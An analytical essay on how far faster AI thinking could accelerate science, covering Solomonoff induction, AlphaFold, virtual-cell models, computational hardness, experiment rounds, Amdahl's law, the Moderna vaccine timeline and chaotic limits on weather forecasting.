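Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. To predict the next digit in a stream of binary digits, the method considers every computer program that could have produced the digits so far. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. The probability of each possible next digit is proportional to the total weight of the programs that output it. Once the next digit is known, the method discards the programs that predicted a different one.

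Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates a theorem he had published in 1978 about how well this works. Let pₜ be the probability the method gives to the next digit being a one, and let qₜ be the true probability. Then, on average over the sequences the source might produce,

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)² + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives the same limit, up to a fixed constant. What is remarkable is that the right-hand side doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is at most about 347, even over an endless stream. A predictor within that total can be wrong by a half on no more than 1,386 occasions, and by a tenth on no more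 than about 35,000.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that people use data very inefficiently. If a simple program generates the data, an ideal reasoner needs surprisingly little of it, and physicists think the basic laws are fairly simple. But K has to cover everything that shapes the data, including accidents of history. What is in a mouse's liver can't be worked out from the laws of physics alone. The human genome alone has about three billion letters, or six billion bits before compression. For a source that complex, the theorem would allow a total squared error of up to about two billion.

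Stored data can shrink that number. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the example of a source that repeats one complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. Before the first viewing, the limit on total error is about a million. After one viewing it is tiny, because a short program can copy the picture. Similarly, a machine that has read the genome doesn't need to learn it again. The limit can also rise. Solomonoff imagines a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then gets questions about linguistics. The shortest program that can answer both is much longer, so the theorem allows large new errors.

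The theorem also has limits that matter more for science. Nobody can carry out the method, because it would require checking infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without showing whether they will produce anything. Solomonoff says the best anyone can do is find as many heavily weighted programs as possible in the time available. The theorem bounds the total error over the whole stream, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is good. Even a predictor that matches the true probabilities can't be certain what a random source will produce next.

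Most importantly, the theorem covers only predicting a stream, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a predictor can do well without identifying the stream's true source. Two theories that agree about every digit in the stream can keep their relative weights forever. This is harmless for prediction alone, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to intervene, for example by giving a drug, because the two theories might agree about untreated patients and disagree about treated ones.

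### Mathematics, where no experiment is needed

Progress in mathematics isn't limited by data. The consequences of a set of axioms are already fixed, so a mathematician who can't prove a theorem lacks an idea or computing power. A computer can check a proof in minutes if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean.

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best AI score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI released after addressing errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The problems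 also have known answers, so a high score doesn't show that a system can choose good questions or settle open ones.

Better evidence on open questions comes from *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), in which OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with Lean proofs, but mathematicians outside the company have not yet checked most of the collection, and OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof shows that the argument is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Genewein and colleagues are similarly cautious about another recent result, describing AI-written refutations of a well-known computer science conjecture as "candidate" refutations.

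Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, this is fast progress, and it counts against the view that machines can only repeat what people have written. It is still consistent with the slow-data thesis, because if a shortage of observations holds back biology, AI should advance first in a subject that needs no observations.

### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

The strongest case for getting more out of existing data comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the story that Kelly quoted in 2008, a superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to doing this for natural proteins.

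*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes how the program works. It takes a protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. A neural network combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures to predict each atom's position. The researchers tested the program in CASP, a competition to predict newly measured structures that the organisers hold back. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

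By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand for every structure that laboratories had measured. Measuring a structure can take months or years, but these predictions did not require a new experiment for each protein.

But AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that began in 1971 with seven structures and had well over 100,000 by the time of the competition. Thousands of laboratories had already done the slow work of determining those structures by experiment, and had recorded them in a common format. Evolution also supplied data, because the proteins of surviving species show which mutations a protein can tolerate. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when the program can find fewer than about 30 related sequences.

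Jumper and colleagues added to the training data by having AlphaFold predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, then training it again on its most confident predictions. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, trained an open copy of AlphaFold on deliberately reduced data. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it came close to its full accuracy. The archive had that many structures by around 2000. This suggests that people had enough measured structures some twenty years before they had the right algorithm, although sequence databases were also much smaller then and computers much less powerful.

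So AlphaFold supports both sides, though it favours Yudkowsky on the narrow question of whether people leave a lot of information in their archives unused. It can't show how many other questions are like protein folding. The Protein Data Bank contained tens of thousands of correct answers to the question AlphaFold had to answer, but no archive contains that many safe and effective treatments for Alzheimer's disease. A protein's structure is useful for designing a drug, but researchers can't tell from it whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

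### When a simulation can replace an experiment

An AI that lacks data might try to generate its own by simulation. This works when someone knows the equations and the starting conditions and has enough computing power. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies partly on simulations to judge whether its weapons would still work. The physics is well understood, and engineers can check their programs against records of more than a thousand earlier explosions.

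In chemistry, the equations are known and the computing is the problem. Rathmanner and Hutter note that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, could in principle predict essentially all chemical processes, but that the calculations are infeasible for almost anything non-trivial. Chemists use approximations instead. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, says that a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and that the work is still hard. How much a trillionfold increase helps depends on how fast the cost of a calculation grows with N, the size of the system:

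| Cost of the calculation | What a trillionfold more computing allows |
|---|---|
| Grows as N², as in the fastest and least accurate methods | A system a million times larger |
| Grows as N⁷, as in a standard high-accuracy method | A system about 50 times larger |
| Grows as 2ᴺ, as in an exact calculation | 40 more particles |

Another trillionfold increase would bring the same gain again, so a very intelligent chemist would put most of their effort into better approximations. AI has already helped with those. But an approximation has to be checked, usually against a measurement or a calculation that takes more computing.

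Simulating a whole cell is far beyond any of this. A human cell has roughly 100 trillion atoms, and atom-by-atom simulations usually advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. If each atom takes a thousand arithmetic operations per step, simulating one second of the cell's life would take more than a million years on a computer that does a billion billion operations a second. Better hardware and shortcuts could cut this time enormously, but the simulation would still need the atoms' starting positions, and in some systems a small error in those soon ruins the result.

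Biologists therefore don't usually try to simulate a cell from its atoms. They want to model it at the level of genes and proteins. But nobody knows every protein that a given protein affects, or by how much, so many of the equations for such a model are missing, and more computing doesn't supply them.

### Virtual cells

Some researchers hope that a neural network can learn the missing rules from data, as AlphaFold did. Such a "virtual cell" would predict how a cell responds to switching a gene on or off, so biologists could try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising in the laboratory. Developers have trained large models for this on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells.

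Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods. One test used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models were given data on all the single changes and half the pairs, and had to predict the effects of the other half. The simple method predicted each pair's effect by adding up the effects of the two single changes. All seven models had larger errors than the simple method.

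In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training data. None consistently did better than a simple linear model, or even than predicting the average response every time.

Most of these experiments change only a small part of a cell's gene activity, so a measure that averages over many genes may favor a method that predicts very little change. A model could score poorly on average and still be good at picking out the few genes a biologist cares about. But the adding method does predict changes, and it still beat the models. The models were also only those available by 2025, and the title includes the words "not yet". Later models may improve on them, as AlphaFold did on predecessors that were unimpressive for years.

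Another result from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues helps explain the failure. Their linear model gained little from information learned from large collections of undisturbed cells, and more from experiments that changed genes in another type of cell. We would expect this if many theories about which gene controls which make the same predictions about undisturbed cells. Millions more observations of such cells would then supply hardly any bits about which theory is right, while an experiment that changes a gene would supply many. A virtual cell may well become possible, but biologists will probably have to do a great many of these experiments first.

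### Does computational hardness limit a superintelligence?

Another argument for limits on pure thought is that many problems are too hard to compute even with all the data. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes. Computer scientists call the problem NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that always finds the best route without the computing time growing very rapidly as cities are added. If most useful problems are like this, the argument goes, a machine with a thousand times more computing power would solve only slightly larger ones and achieve only slightly more.

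Naam applied the argument to AI that designs AI. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Doubling the designer's ability multiplies what it can design by the square root of two, or about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of two. Adams (2026) argued in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that fears about superintelligence rest on intuitions about the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, and that computational complexity is a firmer basis for judging what AI can do.

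Gwern replies that the argument depends on many premises, nearly all of them weak. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst case and an exact answer, and people seldom need either. By 2007, for example, researchers had a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Such proofs also don't account for how fast a particular machine runs, so two agents can face the same steep rise in difficulty and still differ greatly in what they can solve. Naam's scenario, in which an AI can design only a successor less intelligent than itself, makes little sense because the AI could just copy itself.

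Gwern also argues that small gains in performance can have large consequences. A slight advantage can be enough to win a competition, as in the earlier chess example. Returns per neuron also seem to diminish from mice to cats to humans, yet humans have transformed the planet.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that computational hardness makes superintelligence impossible or harmless. Protein folding illustrates it well. Some general versions of the problem are NP-hard, and Naam had used it as an example of the difficulty. AlphaFold learned the patterns of natural proteins rather than solving the general problem. Natural proteins fold reliably because evolution got rid of most of those that didn't.

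The city tour also shows a limit on what greater intelligence can gain. If existing software already finds a route within 0.05 per cent of the best one, a superintelligence can shorten that route by at most 0.05 per cent. Where good approximations exist, they remove the barrier but also leave little room for improvement. How much room is left varies from problem to problem, and cannot be inferred from a problem being NP-hard.

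Computational hardness still matters. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* argues that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the difficulty of approximating an average case. For example, sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory suggests. A comment under *Many common problems are NP-hard, and why that matters for AI* mostly agrees with Gwern but calls complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances". Modern encryption depends on hardness, and its designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case and have no useful approximation, so that half a correct key is usually no help.

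Gwern points out that spies seldom break encryption by attacking the mathematics. They intercept a computer in the post, tap a cable or steal the key. For self-driving cars, which may see less well than people do, he suggests adding laser range-finders. Both are good ways to avoid a hard computation, and both work by collecting information that the machine did not have before. Similarly, when a molecule would take too much computation to model, chemists make some of it and measure what it does. This can use far fewer resources than the computation, but it takes as long as the reaction does.

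## How waiting for experiments limits the speed of learning

A chemist often has to see how one reaction turns out before deciding which to run next. Suppose a project proceeds in rounds, where a round is a batch of experiments run at the same time, and researchers need its results before they can choose the next batch. Then

learning time = number of rounds × (length of a round + thinking time between rounds)

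If a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each lasting a month and followed by a month of thought, it takes 40 months. A machine that thinks a million times faster would do all the thinking in about a minute, but the experiments would still take 20 months. To finish sooner, it would have to shorten the rounds or need fewer of them.

The number of rounds depends partly on how much each experiment reveals. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, gave a way to work this out in advance, for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. The expected information is

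I = H(before) − average H(after)

where H is the researcher's uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to one bit of uncertainty, 1,024 amount to ten, and certainty is zero. The average covers every result the experiment might give, weighted by its probability. A bit of evidence, as defined earlier, describes what an actual result does to the odds, while Lindley's measure is a forecast that a researcher can make before there is a result.

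A reliable yes-or-no test between two equally likely hypotheses yields one bit of information. If the test gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, it yields 0.53 bits on average. A reliable test of something the researcher was already 90 per cent sure of yields 0.47 bits on average.

Choosing experiments well can save a lot of time. Someone looking for one faulty part among 1,024 needs about 512 tests on average if they test the parts one at a time, but only ten if they can test half the remaining parts together each time. If every part is equally likely to be the faulty one, no method can average fewer than ten tests, because a yes-or-no test yields at most one bit of information. A superintelligence therefore couldn't find the part in fewer tests on average than a competent technician who already knew the halving method.

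### When each result decides the next experiment

Suppose an investigation needs ten yes-or-no findings, and each finding determines which experiment is worth doing next. A researcher who works one step at a time needs ten rounds and ten experiments. To finish sooner, she can run experiments before she knows whether she will need them. There is one possible first experiment, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on, so running them all at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments. With two rounds, she can cover the first five steps with 31 experiments, see which of the 32 branches she is on, and run 31 more to cover the last five.

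| Rounds | Experiments |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 1 | 1,023 |

Going from ten rounds to five adds only five experiments, but going from two rounds to one adds 961. The number of experiments also depends heavily on how many results each one can have. With ten possible results at every step instead of two, a single round would take about 1.1 billion experiments, and two rounds would take 22,222.

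A researcher who guesses each finding correctly nine times in ten does much better. She can run at once all ten experiments on the path she expects. Every result up to and including her first wrong guess is useful, and she then plans a new path from that point. This takes 1.9 rounds and 14.5 experiments on average, compared with 5.5 rounds and 32.5 experiments for a researcher who guesses correctly half the time. So intelligence can replace waiting if it improves the guesses. Whether it does depends on how much the existing data show about the answer, and if they show nothing, even a brilliant researcher can guess no better than anyone else.

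Other searches need no sequence at all. Suppose one blood sample among 1,024 contains a virus. A laboratory can number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and prepare ten pools. The first pool mixes a little of every sample whose first digit is a one, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. The positive pools spell out the infected sample's number. This takes ten tests and one round, because every test is useful whatever the others show. (With two infected samples the pattern becomes ambiguous, and the laboratory would need more pools.)

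The ten findings and the blood samples both involve 1,024 possible outcomes, so both require ten bits of information. They differ only in whether the researcher can choose the questions in advance, so counting bits isn't enough to show how long an investigation will take.

In some investigations, the experiments can't all be run at once, however large the budget. The apple breeder from the first section can plant a thousand crosses in one spring, but can't breed a second generation until the first has flowered. Similarly, an engineer needs a working engine before testing how it wears out.

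### How much a few large batches can achieve

Statisticians have studied how much researchers lose by experimenting in a few rounds. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) uses clinical trials as its main example, because doctors treat patients in groups and use one group's results to design the next trial. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown and noisy payoffs. In the paper's version, there are two treatments and T patients. The loss, which statisticians call regret, is how much worse the patients do in total than if all of them had received the better treatment.

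Perchet and colleagues' policy gives the two treatments equally often until one is clearly better, and then gives only that one. If the results are still unclear when the last batch begins, everyone in it gets the treatment with the higher average so far. If a doctor could see every result before treating the next patient, the worst-case loss would grow as √T. With M batches, it grows as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)), apart from logarithmic factors. The table leaves out those factors and constants, so its last column is useful only for comparing rows.

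| Batches | Worst-case loss grows as | With a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^0.67 | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^0.57 | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^0.53 | 1,600 |
| One patient at a time | T^0.50 | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit of learning along the way comes from the first one or two looks at the results. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of treatments. With two treatments, three batches and a million patients, their formula puts the first look after roughly 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000. They proved that the number of batches needed to match the patient-by-patient rate grows only as log log T, where T is the number of patients, so squaring the number of patients adds about one batch. They also found that adjusting the batch sizes in response to results barely helps.

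A stricter standard requires more batches. When one treatment is far better than the other, a doctor who sees every result can notice early and stop giving patients the worse one. Matching that performance takes a number of batches that grows roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of patients, which is about 14 for a million patients.

These results assume that somebody can list all the treatments at the start, and that each patient's outcome provides information about one of them. Under those conditions, a few big rounds do nearly as well as a million small ones, which seems to favour a fast-moving AI. The researcher with ten findings to make is in a different position, because the first result determines which later experiments are relevant. The theory applies well to choosing among existing drugs and much less well to inventing one, where a failed trial may give a chemist the idea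 for the next molecule.

### Which waits are physical

The rate of a chemical reaction depends on its conditions. Many reactions go about twice as fast when they are ten degrees Celsius warmer, and a catalyst can speed some up more than a millionfold. These methods are much less useful for studying what happens inside a living body, because enough heat kills it and a catalyst may change the process under study.

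Experiments that need cells to multiply have to wait for them to divide. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day. Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, which is about ten hours for the bacterium and a month for the human cells. A laboratory that starts with a million human cells needs only ten doublings, or about ten days. But it still can't make each cell divide much faster, and starting with more cells doesn't help if the experiment is about what happens after 30 divisions.

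Ageing in people is even slower to study, so biologists often use animals with short lives. The roundworm *C. elegans* lives two or three weeks, which lets them fit about 17 lifespans into a year. Mice are more closely related to people but live two or three years. Amodei points out that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. Nobody has shown the same effect in people, and testing for it would take decades unless researchers found a quick measurement that could reliably substitute for lifespan. Short-lived animals help researchers discard bad ideas quickly, but finding out how far a result applies to people requires evidence from people.

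Signal travel time is a firmer limit. Light takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so an operator on Earth may wait 44 minutes to learn how a rover responded to a command. To a machine that thinks 100 times faster than a person, that wait would be like three days. The machine could put a copy of itself on the rover, which would remove the delay for driving but not for anything that needs an answer from Earth.

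Noise can also force a researcher to wait. If single measurements have independent random errors of typical size σ, the average of n of them has an error of about

σ / √n

Halving the error takes four times as many measurements, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For the same reason, the number of patients needed to tell two treatments apart is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in their effects, so a drug with half the benefit needs a trial about four times as large. Amodei argues that this is much of why clinical trials are slow, since the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months. An AI that designed a drug with twice the benefit could test it on about a quarter of the patients.

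Averaging out noise requires many measurements, which slows learning if they have to happen one after another. A thousand patients can take a pill on the same day, but an economist who studies how one country responds to recessions has to wait for more recessions. A better instrument helps in both cases, because if it has a tenth of the random error, one measurement is as precise as the average of a hundred from the old one. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same every time, as when scales always read a gram too high.

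Quantum mechanics limits how precise any measurement can be. With n independent particles, such as photons, the error again falls as 1/√n. Physicists can do better by linking the particles in a quantum state called entanglement, but even then the error can fall no faster than 1/n. Most experiments in biology and medicine are so far from this limit that it makes no practical difference.

Amodei describes several bottlenecks, and a reply to him in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* questions how anyone could be confident that there are "0 ways to speed them up or circumvent them". The doubt is reasonable, since the travel time of light is the only wait above that no invention can reduce, and people have already found ways around many of the others. But somebody has to find each new way and check that it works, which usually takes experiments. For example, showing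 that a worm or a dish of cells predicts what happens in people requires comparing it with what happens in people.

### Amdahl's law

If the experiments stay the same and only the thinking gets faster, it is easy to calculate how much time an AI would save. Call the project's original duration 1, and let p be the share of it that people spend thinking while nothing else can proceed. The other 1 − p goes on waiting and physical work. If thinking becomes s times faster, the thinking part shrinks to p/s, so the project now takes (1 − p) + p/s. It has therefore sped up by a factor of

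1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that can't run in parallel limit how much extra processors can speed it up. Thorstad's algorithm, a tenth of which is hard to speed up, is an example.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
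| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |

Slow experiments cause diminishing returns to faster thinking. If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, a machine that thinks ten times faster already gets most of the possible benefit. Going from 100 times faster to infinitely fast would save only about 1% of the time still needed.

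The law assumes that waiting time stays the same, but a better thinker would try to reduce it. Suppose a project is half thinking and half waiting, and an AI thinks 100 times faster and chooses experiments so well that it needs only a fifth of the rounds. As fractions of the original project time, waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and thinking from 0.5 to 0.005, so the project goes about 9.5 times faster. Almost all the improvement beyond a factor of two comes from needing fewer rounds, so for a project like this the quality of an AI's ideas matters much more than their speed.

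Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could achieve that only if waiting and physical work now took up no more than a tenth of the time, which seems unlikely for research on cells and animals. He relies instead on parallel work and better ideas. He argues that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He adds that some were possible years before anyone made them. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which grew out of repeated DNA sequences that biologists had noticed in bacteria in the 1980s, some 25 years before anyone used them to edit genes. But a lack of insight doesn't explain the whole delay, because biologists needed experiments, completed only in 2007, to show that the sequences belong to a bacterial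 immune system.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress in biology could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. A year is long enough for only 12 consecutive month-long rounds of experiments, and is less than half of a mouse's lifespan. His forecast of a tenfold speed-up is a guess, because nobody has counted how many consecutive rounds the next century of biology requires.

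### A vaccine designed in three days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was designed within days but took almost a year to be authorised, even though the project was urgent and well funded. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) dates the release of the virus's genetic sequence to 10 January 2020, while a 2020 letter from Moderna to a US senator gives 11 January. Within a day of the release, the researchers had added two stabilising changes to the design of the virus's spike protein, using only a computer. Moderna and the US government's Vaccine Research Center settled the vaccine's sequence on 13 January, according to Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. The FDA, the US drug regulator, authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 343 days after the virus's sequence was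 released.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 to 13 January | 3 |
| First batch, up to first human dose | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Start of Phase 1 to start of Phase 2 | 16 March to 29 May | 74 |
| Start of Phase 2 to start of Phase 3 | 29 May to 27 July | 59 |
| Start of Phase 3 to authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

Designing the vaccine took less than one per cent of the project's time, so if it had been instant, the vaccine would have arrived only three days earlier. People also had to plan trials and analyse results, but even if that had held everything up for another 30 days, infinitely fast thinking would have made the project only about 1.1 times faster.

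Much of the remaining time was not spent waiting on biology, and manufacturing accounted for a good part of the early delay. Moderna finished the first batch for human use on 7 February, 25 days after settling the sequence, and shipped it 42 days after settling the sequence, once it had passed its tests. This was already very fast. Corbett and colleagues estimate that a vaccine made of the protein itself would normally have needed more than a year for the cell lines and clinical-grade material, whereas messenger RNA, which carries instructions for the body to make the protein, takes weeks. A better production method, developed before the pandemic, had already removed most of a year's wait.

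Mass production didn't delay the vaccine, because manufacturers made doses while the trials were still running. CIDRAP's *FDA authorizes Moderna COVID vaccine for emergency use* reported that officials expected to ship 5.9 million doses the following week. In its letter, Moderna explains that companies, investors and the government shared the cost of making vaccines that might never have been approved.

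The trials also overlapped, because Moderna did not need to finish Phase 2 before starting Phase 3. In slides for a meeting at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Moderna (2020) listed the evidence it needed before Phase 3: animal results, a safety report from Phase 2, and Phase 1 data on safety and immune response after the second dose. *Safety and immunogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 variant mRNA vaccine boosters in healthy adults* reports that Phase 2 enrolment ran until 8 July, so the last volunteers were due their second dose in early August, after Phase 3 had begun.

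Recruitment for Phase 3 took 88 days, from 27 July to 23 October, partly because Moderna slowed enrolment to make sure the trial included enough people from minority groups. Regulatory review took only 18 days, from Moderna's application on 30 November to authorisation.

The biological delay was mostly due to the immune system and the spread of the virus. *From Bench to the Clinic* describes how participants had two injections 28 days apart, and researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so nobody could contribute to the main result until 42 days after the first injection. Then the researchers had to wait for people to catch Covid-19. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports the results for 30,420 volunteers: 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 94.1 per cent. Because the effect was so large, 196 cases were more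 than enough to detect it. With twice as many volunteers, cases would have accumulated about twice as fast. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have been faster still, but riskier for them.

Even if recruitment, manufacture and paperwork had taken no time, Phase 1 would still have needed about six weeks for two doses and an immune response. Phase 3 would have needed 28 days between doses, then the two months of typical follow-up that the FDA wanted in case side effects appeared late. Together these come to about 130 days, so removing every other delay would have made the project about 2.6 times faster. The 130 days isn't a strict physical minimum, because the two months of follow-up was a judgement about acceptable risk.

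Amodei thinks such vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Giving two doses and waiting two weeks after the second takes 42 days, which leaves less than three weeks for everything else, and making the first batch alone took longer than that. Approval in two months therefore seems to require either a single dose or regulators willing to rely on antibodies and animal tests instead of data on illnesses in people. A single dose was a serious possibility, since Corbett and colleagues found that one injection fully protected the lungs of mice exposed to the virus seven weeks later, and suggested considering a one-dose schedule in an outbreak.

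The vaccine design from January 2020 turned out to be good enough, and the trials didn't lead anyone to change it. But nobody could have known that from the design alone. The German company CureVac also made a messenger-RNA vaccine with the same two stabilising changes to the spike, and its large trial in 2021 found an efficacy of only about 48 per cent. New variants, the dose and the chemistry of the RNA may each explain part of the difference. Someone with a much better understanding of immunity might have predicted the result, but the data available in January 2020 may not have been enough to gain that understanding.

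The three-day design also depended on years of earlier experiments. Researchers had worked out the two stabilising changes on related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, and had shown that a MERS vaccine built the same way protected mice. Bancel (2020), in *Moderna’s mRNA Vaccine Against COVID-19 Receives FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, adds that Moderna had spent ten years on the technology and had already tested messenger-RNA vaccines on more than 2,000 people in nine trials. Corbett and colleagues propose doing similar groundwork on the 24 other virus families known to infect people. Those experiments would take just as long as they would during an outbreak, but researchers would have the results before one began.

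## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Simulating a process instead of waiting for it requires knowing its starting state. In chaotic systems, any error in that state grows until the simulation is useless. Two copies of a chaotic system that start almost identically drift apart exponentially, until they are no more alike than two copies picked at random. This can happen even when the system's rules involve no randomness.

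Let δ be the error in the starting measurement. While the error is small, it grows on average to δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is a constant of the system. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, it lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days. The Lyapunov time is then 2.9 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 2.9 × ln(1,000), or about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Greater intelligence can reduce the initial error δ, through better instruments or better use of the observations, but it can't reduce the error growth rate λ, which is a property of the system.

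### A horizon that stays finite

The formula puts no upper limit on T. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that some systems are much harder to predict than it implies, because they contain motion on many scales and errors grow faster on the smaller ones. A gust of wind changes within seconds, a thunderstorm within an hour and a winter storm over several days. Better measurements confine the starting error to smaller motions, where it grows faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

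Suppose that an error in motions of one size takes a certain time to spoil the forecast of motions twice as large, and that the last of these steps, up to the largest storms, takes five days. If each step takes 0.63 times as long as the next one up, the forecast lasts at most

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

| Size of the motions where the error starts, relative to the largest | Forecast lasts |
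|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.0 days |
| 1/8 | 10.1 days |
| 1/32 | 12.2 days |
| About a thousandth | 13.4 days |
| About a millionth | 13.5 days |

Going from a thousandth to a millionth adds only about three hours. The five days is an illustration, but the 0.63 comes from turbulence theory. If the wind's energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) falls as k^(−p), the time per step is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). With p = 5/3, doubling the wavenumber multiplies the time by 0.63. With p = 3, every step takes equally long, so the sum has no limit and perfect measurements would allow forecasts of any length.

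The atmosphere has both kinds of motion. Sun and Zhang, in *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability*, put p at 3 for large weather systems. p is closer to 5/3 for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres. Whether the atmosphere has a finite prediction horizon therefore depends on how strongly its small motions disturb the large ones. Researchers have mostly studied this with detailed models.

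### How far ahead weather forecasts could reach

The best-known estimate comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They used the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the globe into cells about 9 kilometres across. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, with starting states that differed by as much as real measurements might be wrong. They then repeated the forecasts with differences a tenth as large.

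At the time, day-to-day weather forecasts were useful about ten days ahead, up from seven days 30 years earlier. Cutting the starting error tenfold extended this by up to five days. In one case, two forecasts with almost identical starting states disagreed completely by day 15. One predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where the weather turned out normal or slightly warm. Neither predicted the cold spell that hit northern Europe.

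These experiments treat the model as perfect, so they measure how fast two simulated atmospheres diverge. Nobody can check the result directly, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Five days would still be valuable. Zhang and colleagues note that the average five-day forecast of an Atlantic hurricane's track in 2016 was more accurate than the two-day forecast in 1990.

Forecasters now use AI models that learn from about 40 years of records how one global weather map turns into the next. Once trained, these models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones and are more accurate by common measures for up to ten days, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). Yet this gain in speed has not even doubled how far ahead day-to-day forecasts reach.

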